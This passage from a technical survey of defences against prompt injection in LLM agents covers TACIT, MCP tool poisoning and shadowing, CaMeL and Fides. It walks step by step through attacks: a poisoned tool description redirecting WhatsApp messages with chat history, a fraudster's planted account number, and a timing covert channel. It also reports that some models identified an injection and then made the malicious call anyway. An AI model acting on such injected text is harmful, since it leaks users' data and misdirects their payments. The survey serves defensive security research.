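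In the simplest case, a value with the capture set *C* is allowed where the program expects the set *D* only if

*C* ⊆ *D*.

Code that lets its helper functions use the files `f` and `g` accepts a function that uses only `f`, while code that allows its helpers no capabilities accepts only pure functions.

Capture sets also control how long a program keeps a capability. To work with files, the program calls `requestFileSystem` with a directory and a block of code. Inside the block, it has a capability for that directory, from which it can derive handles for individual files. The capability stops being valid when the block ends, whereas access through a caretaker lasts until someone turns off the switch. The compiler doesn't let the block return anything whose capture set includes the capability, such as a file handle or a function that uses one. One agent in the experiments tried to return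 a list of file handles, and the compiler rejected the program.

Earlier object-capability systems forbid global references, since any code could use them. Scala can permit them because the compiler records their use in the capture set, as it does for any other capability.

### A program that compiles and one that doesn't

TACIT puts sensitive data in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can't take the contents out, but it can pass a function to the wrapper's `map` operation, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result. `map` accepts only pure functions.

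Suppose the firm marks part of its mail directory as classified, and the user asks how much the paper supplier is owed. The model could write this program, adapted from examples by Odersky and colleagues:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/mail") {
  val invoice = readClassified("/mail/private/supplier.txt")
  val question = invoice.map(text => s"What amount is due? $text")
  println(chat(question))
}
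```

The function in the third line puts a question in front of the email's text. It uses no capability, so it has the type `String -> String` and `map` accepts it. The fourth line sends the wrapped question to a second model and prints the wrapped answer.

The compiler rejects this program:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/mail") {
  val invoice = readClassified("/mail/private/supplier.txt")
  invoice.map(text => println(text))
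}
```

Here the function would print the email itself, and the agent could read it. Printing requires an input/output capability, which we can call `io`. The function then has the type `String ->{io} Unit`, and `{io}` isn't a subset of the empty set that `map` requires. The compiler rejects the program before any of it runs and returns an error message so the model can try again. Writing the text to an ordinary file or sending it over the network inside `map` fails for the same reason.

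Most languages offer ways around their own type checks. Casts tell the compiler to treat a value as a different type, and reflection lets a program inspect itself while it runs. TACIT compiles the agent's code in a safe mode that forbids unchecked casts and reflection. A program could also leak the email's text by deliberately failing with that text in the error message, so a later version of TACIT for the AgentDojo tests hides any error inside `map`. But a faulty program can then appear to the agent to have worked while the user sees nothing.

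### Two output channels and a second model

When the first program prints its answer, the text goes to the agent's normal output, which the harness adds to the model's context, and over a secure channel to the user's terminal. Both carry the same text for ordinary values, but for a classified value the user sees "€1,840" and the agent sees only `Classified(****)`.

The protection lasts across requests. If the user then asks whether the amount is higher than last month's, the model can write a program that compares the two wrapped amounts. The answer is also wrapped, so only the user sees it. Odersky and colleagues consider this an advantage over CaMeL, an earlier defense that labels data at run time, because a value loses its labels when it enters a model's context as ordinary text. The user can still undo TACIT's protection by pasting the answer back into the chat.

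Pure functions can sort and calculate but can't interpret an email, so the program calls a second model through `chat`. This model should run locally, without tools or memory of earlier requests. Odersky and colleagues treat it as trusted, but they assume that the cloud model that writes the programs might cooperate fully with an attacker. The compiler ensures that the second model's answer stays wrapped, but it can't ensure that the service behind `chat` discards each request, so the firm has to arrange that itself.

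An email can still mislead the second model. That model has no tools, so it can't send the email anywhere, but it can give the user a false amount or a fraudster's account number.

### The classified wrapper compared with a sealed box

The wrapper and Morris's box both let a component pass on a value it can't read, but they differ in what else the component can do.

| | Morris's sealed box | TACIT's classified wrapper |
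|---|---|---|
| Who can close it | Whoever holds that pair's Seal | Any program |
| Who can open it | Whoever holds that pair's Unseal | Someone with an access permission, which the agent lacks |
| What a carrier can do with the contents | Nothing | Transform them with pure functions |
| When the system stops an attempt to look inside | When the program runs | Before the program runs |

The wrapper is more useful to an agent that has to work with the data. It resembles Morris's arrangement with a public Seal and a private Unseal. Any program can wrap a value, so a wrapped invoice record isn't evidence that the mail reader wrote it. The payments sub-agent would need a separate check of origin, such as a trademark that only the mail reader can apply.

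A program can also create as many separate pairs of Morris's seals as it needs, so the invoice path and the payroll path can each have their own. The wrapper in TACIT's published library doesn't separate data this way, so a program that may write to two classified files can copy the contents of one into the other, even if different people read them.

### Paying an invoice that the agent can't read

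The office assistant's model can write a program that checks whether the wrapped invoice is due, but the answer is wrapped too, so the program can't use it to decide whether to pay. The program also can't pay inside `map` if the bank tool requires a capability, and outside `map` it doesn't have the account number. Trusted code therefore has to open the wrapper and make the payment, preferably after comparing the payee with the supplier register.

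Odersky and colleagues seem to have relaxed the rule when they adapted TACIT to AgentDojo's banking tasks. In their published interface, the function for sending money requires no capability, and they tell the model that side effects inside `map` happen immediately. A program could therefore apparently read a bill and pay it without unwrapping anything. The model that writes the program still never receives the bill, so an instruction hidden in the bill can't change the program. But the account number comes from the bill, and the compiler can't distinguish the supplier's number from a fraudster's.

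This is a gap in their general argument. They argue that a harmful injection must either send private data to an unauthorized destination or trigger an action outside the agent's capabilities. An injection that changes an account number can cause harm without doing either, because the payments sub-agent has permission to make payments.

### Tests with secret files

For their main safety test, Odersky and colleagues gave an agent a sample software project with a directory of secrets, including API keys and a database. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. Another 11 trials had a malicious user. In five, the user asked for the secrets, and in six, the user pretended to be someone entitled to them, such as an administrator replacing passwords in an emergency. Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in the classified wrapper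 and once with them as plain text. The table gives the percentage of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model and type of trial | With the wrapper | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injections | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious users | 100 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all trials | 100 | 98.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5, injections | 100 | 97.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious users | 100 | 27.3 |
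| MiniMax M2.5, all trials | 100 | 91.6 |

Injections account for 120 of the 131 trials, so the totals make the unprotected models look safer against malicious users than they were. Without the wrapper, MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets to 8 of the 11 malicious users.

On their own, 131 trials without a leak are consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 2.3%. A better reason for confidence is that the compiler applies the same rule to every program, whichever model wrote it. Most of the attacks tried to persuade the model, though some injections contained ready-made Scala code for reading the secret files. A specialist looking for a flaw in the compiler would be a harder test.

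The wrapper didn't reduce the agents' usefulness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Claude's large difference is an artifact of the setup. Without the wrapper, Claude often ran out of time or turns, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

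They also ran two other models on AgentDojo's four standard sets of tasks. Only one of 1,926 attacks succeeded, and whether it counts as a success is debatable. The attacker wanted the agent to recommend a certain hotel, and the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's. There are no figures for these models without a defense, so it is unclear how many attacks TACIT itself stopped. TACIT completed fewer office tasks than CaMeL with OpenAI's o4-mini-high (52.9% against 81.4%), but more travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.3% against 1.4%).

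### The cost of writing Scala

Scala with capture checking is rare in models' training data, so models might write it badly. Odersky and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. They ran each task ten times, with ordinary tool calls and with Scala programs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with tool calls first.

| Model | Airline | Shop |
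|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 → 45.2 | 53.3 → 57.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 → 61.0 | 75.1 → 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 → 58.6 | 74.6 → 75.5 |

Scores rose by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues credit the compiler's error messages and the clearly structured results that the Scala functions return. The capability rules probably contributed little, because the models rarely had to deal with capture sets. In the published interface, for example, a program can cancel a reservation using only its ID. The test is good evidence that models can write Scala but weaker evidence that they can work under strict capability rules.

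SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, is more informative on that point because the agent had to use TACIT's capabilities for files and commands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 125 of the problems (41.7%) with TACIT and 130 (43.3%) with ordinary tools, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On τ²-bench, between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs needed a retry after an error, and one or two retries were usually enough. Checking a typical program takes less than a second. Developers also have to write the library and describe each tool in Scala. The shared code is about 1,000 lines long, and the tool descriptions for the airline and the shop take a few hundred lines each.

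### Leaks the compiler can't see

A pure function can't print a secret, but it can take longer to run for some secrets than for others. A malicious model that can time its programs could use this covert channel to learn a ten-digit account number one bit at a time, with about 34 programs. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge the channel but don't try to close it. Lampson's remedy, a fixed delay, would make every program as slow as the slowest one allowed.

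External commands leave a larger gap in the isolation. A program can request permission to run certain commands, but the compiler cannot control what a command does once it starts. An example in the library's documentation grants permission to run Python, and a Python script can normally read any file its operating system account can read. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific, safe commands and running them in a sandbox.

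A sandbox can't replace the type check, however. If an agent may read a private file and send text to its cloud model, it can copy the file's contents into the model's context using only those two permissions, without crossing a sandbox boundary. The wrapper prevents this leak because it controls where the data goes after the agent has read it.

The guarantee also depends on the compiler, the library and the software that runs the programs. Library authors can exempt a module from safe mode by marking it as safe, a claim that only they check. Machine-checked proofs exist for the type system behind capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues note that safe mode as a whole still lacks one.

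### Message paths between agents

TACIT's experiments all use a single agent. For systems with several agents, Odersky and colleagues propose that an agent grant a sub-agent some of its own capabilities, and that the compiler reject any program in which the sub-agent tries to use capabilities it wasn't granted. The message paths between agents could be capabilities too. Odersky and colleagues leave a full evaluation to future work.

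In the office assistant, the setup code could create two channels, one for invoice records and one for payment orders, and hand out each channel's ends separately.

| Component | References it holds |
|---|---|
| Mail reader | The mailbox; the sending end of the invoice path |
| Orchestrator | The receiving end of the invoice path; the supplier register; the sending end of the order path |
| Payments sub-agent | The receiving end of the order path; one payment at the bank |
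| Calendar plug-in | The calendar |

Each end of a path is a channel token. The calendar plug-in holds none of these tokens, so it can't intercept the messages. If an email with injected instructions leads the mail reader's model to write a program that sends a payment order, the program doesn't compile.

TACIT's current server would need changes before it could provide this. A program can leave variables in a session for later programs to use. One of the server's tools lists the IDs of all active sessions, and another runs code in a session given its ID. If the calendar plug-in and the orchestrator shared a server, the plug-in could apparently run a program in the orchestrator's session and replace the variable `invoice` with a false record. The builder could give each component its own server, or remove the listing tool and make the session IDs unguessable.

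The compiler also can check only the code it receives. If the firm rents its mail reader from another company, that company may use a different language, and the firm can't verify how the company checks its programs. The firm can still keep the real references on its own side and let the rented agent send requests to them over the network, much as the Endo agent reads its remote directory. The firm's server then has to identify which requests come from the mail reader, so it again needs bound tokens or an authenticated connection.

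## Tool descriptions that redirect another tool's calls

Authenticating a connection identifies the server at the other end, but it doesn't limit how that server's text affects a model. A model needs a description of a tool to use it, and under MCP the tool's own server supplies that description. The calendar plug-in can therefore put text into the orchestrator's context even if the only reference it holds is to the calendar.

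Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term tool poisoning for attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description. In one variety, tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the model uses another tool.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published six days later, describes a shadowing attack on an agent connected to two MCP servers. The trusted server could list the user's WhatsApp chats and send messages, and the attacker's server offered a tool that returned a fact of the day.

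1. The user installs the attacker's server. Its tool has a harmless description, and the user approves it.
2. When the server starts for the second time, it supplies a different description of the same tool. The new text contains a rule about the WhatsApp server's sending tool: messages must go to a certain phone number, with the user's earlier messages attached. It passes the number off as a relay. The client doesn't tell the user that the description has changed.
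3. The client puts both servers' descriptions into the model's context.
4. The user asks the agent to send a message. The model reads the request together with all the descriptions and proposes a call to the genuine WhatsApp tool, with the attacker's number as the recipient and the chat history in the message.
5. The client asks the user to confirm the call. The dialog shows an unfamiliar phone number and what looks like a short greeting. The chat history is in the same field, but so far to the right that the user has to scroll to see it.
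6. The user confirms, and the WhatsApp server sends the message.

The attacker's tool never runs, so a sandbox around its code would not stop the attack. The delayed change also lets the attacker limit the attack to a short period or certain users, which makes it harder to trace. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a similar attack in which the description takes effect only when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you", and the model then forwards the whole conversation.

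Invariant Labs also tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message that contained the instructions. The attack leaked the user's contacts, but only after the researchers made the text look like part of the chat list. They suggest that models may give less weight to a tool's output than to its description.

### Why a channel token doesn't help

The attack works even if the client gives each server its own channel token. The tokens stop the attacker's server from sending anything to the WhatsApp server or reading its replies, but the two servers never exchange messages in this attack.

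Signatures and single-use authorizations don't stop it either, because the model itself proposed the call, as it does with an injected email. The call also stays within the permission the user gave the agent to send WhatsApp messages.

According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), versions of a WhatsApp MCP server before 0.2.1 accepted requests on the user's machine without authentication, so a program that was never meant to send messages could send them. Requiring a token would keep that program out, but it wouldn't stop a model that holds the token from sending messages after reading a misleading tool description.

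The attack follows the rules of the object-capability model. The attacker's server has a path to the language model, the language model has a path to the WhatsApp server, and the tool description is an ordinary message on the first path. The language model connects the two servers just as the orchestrator connects the mail reader and the payments sub-agent.

A narrower capability could have helped. If the user asks the agent to write to Anna, and the harness derives a capability that can message only Anna, a call with the attacker's number fails. But something other than the model has to identify the recipient, for example by having the user pick a name from a contact list.

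### The context as one protection domain

In operating systems, a protection domain is a set of permissions shared by all the code running in it. The system can isolate two programs from each other only if they run in different domains. A model's context works like a single domain shared by everyone whose text is in it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, write the usual arrangement as a formula in which the client joins all the tool descriptions to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. In slightly different notation, let *p* be the system prompt, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ the descriptions of *n* tools, *q* the user's request and *o* the results of earlier calls. The model's next call to tool *i* is then

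*c*ᵢ = *F*ᵢ(*p*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ, *q*, *o*).

Tool *i* is isolated from the author of another tool *j* only if the text of *d*ⱼ makes no difference to *c*ᵢ. For any two texts *d*ⱼ and *d*ⱼ′, with everything else the same, this requires

*F*ᵢ(…, *d*ⱼ, …) = *F*ᵢ(…, *d*ⱼ′, …).

(Models choose their output partly at random, so strictly speaking the two sides should be the probabilities of each possible call.)

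The client doesn't enforce this equation, and the WhatsApp demonstration is a counterexample. Changing only the fact tool's description changed the recipient of the WhatsApp message. Anyone who writes a tool description can therefore try to influence every action that any tool in the context permits. If a firm connects one bank tool and nine harmless ones, each by a different author, all ten authors can try to influence its payments.

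A builder can't require that the equation hold, because legitimate descriptions sometimes mention other tools. For example, a file server may advise the model to use a newer tool instead of an old one. Training can make a model less likely to obey a malicious description, but it can't guarantee that the model won't. Chrome for Developers (2026) bases its advice to people who build browser agents on the same limitation, explaining that a model treats instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, so nobody can guarantee safety inside the model.

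Some vendors don't consider this a flaw. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) describe sending five reports of such problems to four organizations, which rejected all of them. Microsoft replied that the attacker must already control an MCP server, and that its documentation describes those servers as trusted. That is a fair reply if trust is all or nothing, but someone who installs a fact-of-the-day tool trusts it to supply facts, not to choose who receives their messages. Capabilities exist to grant that kind of limited trust, but the limit doesn't hold when tools share a context.

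### How often the attack worked in 2025

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested tool poisoning with 1,348 cases built on 45 real MCP servers. Each case added a poisoned tool to a server's genuine tools and gave the model an ordinary request. The attack counted as successful if the model proposed calling a genuine tool in a way that would do what the attacker wanted, though the test didn't carry out the call.

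The attacks' average success rate across 20 configurations of 16 models was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered a call's arguments, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that added an unrelated call succeeded 26.7% or 36.7% of the time, depending on what triggered them. Wang and colleagues think altered arguments are harder for a model to detect because the model still calls the tool the user wanted.

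Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which counted as a failure because a direct call isn't stealthy. The success rates therefore understate how often the descriptions misled the models.

The wording of an attack strongly affects whether it works. Wang and colleagues took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, which are written to appear in a tool's output, and put them into tool descriptions. The instructions didn't specify when the model should act on them, and they worked on Qwen3-8B at most 0.1% of the time. Invariant Labs had trouble in the other direction, when it moved its attack from a description to a message. A low score therefore doesn't establish that a model is safe, because the attack may not have suited its position in the context.

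Zhang and colleagues ran the tools and checked whether the attack had changed anything, such as a file. Their 2,000 cases cover 12 kinds of attack, including misleading tool names and fake error messages. The average success rate across ten models was 40.35%. It was 20.21% for instructions placed only in a tool description, but this varied widely by model: 66.89% for Claude Sonnet 4, 48.85% for GPT-5 and zero for Llama 3.3 70B.

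### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Both groups conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions and using tools. Zhang and colleagues' results for description attacks fit this conclusion, but their overall results fit it less well. GPT-5 completed more of the users' tasks under attack than any model except DeepSeek-V3.1, yet its average attack success rate of 37.17% was slightly below the overall average.

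Wang and colleagues base the claim largely on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can run with or without a reasoning step before they answer. The table shows the success rates of attacks on these models, in percent.

| Qwen3 model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.0 | 41.8 |
| 14 billion | 5.1 | 27.1 |
| 32 billion | 23.7 | 58.5 |
| 235 billion | 17.2 | 50.6 |

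Reasoning made every model much more vulnerable, but size had no consistent effect. *MCP-ITP* (2026), which refines poisoned descriptions automatically, reports a clearer rise in vulnerability with capability among Qwen3 models, though these are only one family.

The newer results contradict the claim as a general rule. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with 45 attacks in 12 software setups. The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also compared model generations, using WebMCP, a protocol that lets websites offer tools directly to an agent in the browser. The table shows the attack success rates in percent, and its WebMCP figures cover only misleading descriptions.

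| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and Montaruli | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14.5 | Claude Sonnet 5: 1.9 |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | Mistral Large 2: 21.6 | Mistral Large 3: 43.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 75 | Claude Opus 4.6: 38 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o: 72 | GPT-5.4: 78 |

Anthropic's newer models resisted better, Mistral's did worse and OpenAI's barely changed. The most likely explanation is that more capable models are better able to carry out an attack, but their training determines whether they do. Claude Opus 4.8 refused explicitly in 223 of 530 trials (42%), far more often than any model in the 2025 test. But in 4 of the 10 trials where an attack on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

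The 2025 and 2026 percentages aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.9% in Wang and colleagues' test and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's. The gap probably comes more from differences in the attacks and the definition of success than from the model. Shaikh and Montaruli counted an attack only if the software sent a harmful call or contacted the attacker's server. They also didn't measure whether the models could do the tasks without an attack, so a weak model may score well because it completes few tasks of any kind.

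A 0.4% success rate doesn't show that the problem is solved for the best models. The 45 attacks draw on published techniques, which the models may have seen in training, and nobody tailored them to a particular model. A description also enters the context in every session, so an attacker gets many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 sessions would be about 55%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a text that fails once will often fail again, but the attacker can keep changing the text.

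### Pinning descriptions and showing changes

The software between the server and the model could check tool descriptions before the model reads them. Shaikh and Montaruli found no such check in any of the 12 setups, and nine of them had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because it refuses two tools with the same name. It was highest, at 34.4%, for smolagents, a toolkit that has the model write Python code to use its tools. Writing code therefore offers no protection without the kind of compiler check that TACIT adds.

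Pinning is the simplest check. The client stores a hash of each tool's description and argument format when the user approves the tool, and refuses the tool if the hash later changes. This would have stopped the WhatsApp attack at step 2. The client has to make the comparison itself, because a malicious server won't notify it of changes.

Pinning doesn't protect against a description that is malicious from the start, as in Wang and colleagues' test. It also doesn't cover the tool's output, which was enough to carry out the attack in Invariant Labs' second experiment. Legitimate servers also update their descriptions, so somebody has to decide which changes to accept.

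The client can leave that decision to the user by showing the old and new descriptions side by side. The user would probably notice a rule about WhatsApp in a tool that supplies facts, but a rule about account numbers in an accounting tool would be much easier to miss, especially after many harmless updates. The client would also need to show the whole text, unlike the dialog that hid the chat history off to the right. Text in invisible characters could in principle escape the user's notice, but all 209 such attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's test failed.

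Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that flags suspicious descriptions by looking for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they mentioned another tool for a legitimate reason. It missed attacks written as a company policy or in another language, and attacks placed outside the description. A scanner is therefore useful against crude attacks but can't replace the other measures.

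### One context per server

The client could instead start a separate model instance for each server and show it only that server's descriptions. In the formula, the call to tool *i* would no longer depend directly on *d*ⱼ. If the firm gave the calendar plug-in its own sub-agent, the plug-in's description would never reach the model that orders payments.

But the orchestrator still needs a description of what the calendar sub-agent can do. If that description comes from the plug-in, the malicious text is back in the orchestrator's context, so the builder should write a fixed sentence instead. The sub-agent's answers can also carry instructions. The harness could accept only a date from the calendar, but many tasks need richer answers. Designs that separate planning from untrusted text are meant to handle those. Separate contexts also take more model calls and make jobs that need several tools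 at once harder.

### Chrome's guidance for WebMCP

Chrome for Developers similarly recommends limiting each browser agent task to the web origins (roughly, site addresses) it needs. An agent paying an invoice would then ignore tools from an unrelated shopping site. However, the tool descriptions from all the sites the task does need still share a context. A site may also load scripts from an advertiser or another outside company, and an attacker who controls such a script can register tools on the page.

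The guidance also advises agents to ask the user before a tool changes anything, and to assume that every tool does so unless its description or a label called `readOnlyHint` indicates otherwise. This safeguard is weak because the tool's author writes both. Lee and colleagues found that the label can also lead models to call a tool. Adding it to a tool named `audit_logger` led models to call that tool in 87% of trials on average. In another test, with a different tool, the label worked only 6% of the time, so the official-sounding name may have caused much of the effect.

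Chrome for Developers also suggests a critic, a second model that compares each proposed call with the user's request, usually without access to the untrusted text. A critic would have a good chance of detecting that a message to Anna was going to a different number. It would have more trouble with a request like "pay whatever is due this week", because the request names no payee.

For websites, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends sharing tools only with trusted origins and labeling any tool that transfers money, so that the agent can ask for confirmation. These measures protect a site's own tools from other sites, but they don't protect the agent from a malicious site, which can leave out the label.

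Lee and colleagues tested two rules that don't depend on the model's judgment. One ties a tool's name to the origin that first registered it, so that a script can't later replace the tool with its own. Without this rule, two such replacement attacks succeeded 94% and 100% of the time. The other rule restricts what data the agent may pass to third-party tools. With the relevant rule in place, the success rate of each of the five main attacks fell to 0%. The models still called the malicious tools in most trials, but no data reached the attacker.

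The test simulated the rules outside the browser. A real browser treats a script loaded into a page as part of that page's origin, so the browser would also need to record which script registered each tool. The rule on data covers only third-party tools. The WhatsApp attack sent the chat history through the trusted tool, so the client would also have to restrict who that tool can send messages to.

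## Separate contexts for planning and for untrusted text

The harness can check a date that a calendar sub-agent returns, but an email assistant needs whole messages, and any of them may contain an injected instruction. A builder can deal with this by having one model read the email and another decide what to do without reading it.

### Two models and a controller

The software developer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, describes a privileged model, which takes the user's requests and can call tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works as follows:

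1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the email's text and sends the request to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

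The privileged model receives only the names of the variables, so an instruction in the email can't reach it. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model sorts a text into fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though its plan was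 correct.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a system the DeepMind researchers built to fix this. CaMeL keeps the two models but replaces the controller with an interpreter for a restricted version of Python. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a complete program. The reading model extracts information from untrusted text and must return a value of the type the program specifies, such as an email address.

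CaMeL's interpreter tracks which values each value was derived from, and tags each one with its sources and who may read it (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' tags against a policy, then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The reading model's task is easier, so it can be a small model that runs on the user's own computer. The company that provides the planning model then never receives the emails.

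### A planted account number

Suppose the office assistant runs on CaMeL, and the user asks it to pay the invoice in the latest email. The planning model could write this program, adapted from Willison's example:

```python
email = get_last_email()
invoice = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the account number and amount due in [email]",
    output_schema=Invoice,
)
send_money(
    recipient=invoice.account,
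    amount=invoice.amount,
)
```

The email looks like the paper supplier's invoice for €1,840, but it contains a fraudster's account number and a hidden instruction to empty the tax reserve.

1. The planning model writes the program without seeing the email. The program contains one payment, and the hidden instruction can't add another.
2. The reading model extracts the account number and the amount. The attacker can influence this step. The model returns the fraudster's number, perhaps simply because it copies the email accurately, and the number has the right format.
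3. The interpreter tags both values as coming from the email.
4. Before calling `send_money`, the interpreter checks the firm's policy, which requires a trusted recipient. The number came from an email and isn't in the supplier register, so the interpreter stops the payment or asks the user.

The fixed program stops the theft from the tax reserve, but only the policy stops the payment to the fraudster.

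As with AgentCap, the firm can treat the account numbers in its supplier register as trusted, but the amount appears only in the email. The policy must therefore either allow an inflated payment of €4,900 or require the user to approve every such payment.

### Labels on data and access to tools

CaMeL's tags describe values. The interpreter can call every tool, and it reads the tags to decide whether a particular value may go into a particular call. The tags don't give anyone access to a resource, so despite the system's name, they aren't capabilities in Dennis and Van Horn's sense. Adding an untrusted source to a value's tag reduces what a program can do with that value, whereas giving a component another capability increases what the component can do.

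Security researchers call this approach information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the usual rules for combining two values *x* and *y*. If *R* is the set of people who may read a value and *W* the set of people who may have influenced it, then the combined value has

*R* = *R*ₓ ∩ *R*ᵧ and *W* = *W*ₓ ∪ *W*ᵧ.

Suppose Alice and the accountant may read the revenue figures, and Alice, Bob and the accountant may read the supplier list. Only Alice and the accountant may read a summary based on both, so the interpreter blocks any attempt to email it to Bob.

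Labels and capabilities stop different mistakes. A capability that can pay only the paper supplier prevents a payment to the fraudster without any labels. But if an assistant legitimately holds capabilities for both reading the revenue figures and sending email, those capabilities don't stop it from sending the figures to Bob. AgentCap partly combines the two by checking where a payee's account number came from before it issues a token.

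### How well CaMeL works, and what it costs

According to Willison, Debenedetti and colleagues claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, but not that it solves prompt injection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that gives each group of tools to a separate sub-agent under an orchestrator. Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this study. The researchers ran 949 attacks on each of five models, with every agent running CaMeL and no policies set. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

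| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |

Because no policies were set, the test measured only the effect of fixing each program in advance. Without them, the payment to the fraudster in the example above would have gone through. The low starting figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite probably reflects weakness rather than caution, since the model completed only 27.8% of the tasks when nobody attacked it. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against treating GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, because people who adapted their attacks to the target in a large public competition succeeded against every frontier model tested. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, likewise recorded only single-digit attack success rates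 against CaMeL on five other models.

The protection makes agents considerably less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for an orchestrator and four sub-agents, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Many failures occurred because a tool's result showed that the job needed a step the program didn't include. Developers also have to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code to process results it hasn't seen.

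CaMeL is slow, too. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival defense, reports that CaMeL averaged 165 seconds per task on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B. AttriGuard itself took 32 to 41 seconds, about three times as long as an agent with no defense, so CaMeL took roughly 8 to 15 times as long as the undefended agent.

### Fides and tasks that can't be planned in advance

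Some requests can't be turned into a program in advance. If the user asks the assistant to complete today's tasks from a to-do list, the planning model needs the list's contents to write the steps. A CaMeL program can branch on the data it reads, but only to steps that the planning model wrote beforehand. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of tool calls depends on data the agent must first read. The sequence depends on such data in 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 42.9% of the Slack tasks and 43.8% of the banking tasks.

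Fides, a system developed at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. It labels both the data and the planning model's context. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context has, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can read everything else. It can also choose to open a variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label. If the contents were untrusted, the policy blocks any payment the model proposes from then on.

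Fides can also get a limited answer from hidden text. Suppose the user wants the assistant to check the latest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar.

1. The planning model fetches the emails, and Fides hides their text.
2. The planning model asks an isolated reading model whether any email requests a meeting. The answer can only be yes or no.
3. The planning model opens the answer.
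4. If the answer is yes, the reading model extracts the date and participants into another hidden variable.
5. The planning model creates the calendar entry from that variable without seeing its contents.

A fake email can still cause a fake meeting. But "yes" can't contain an instruction, so a policy can reasonably allow the calendar entry even though the answer came from untrusted text. Fides adds the type of each answer to its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry:

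bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string,

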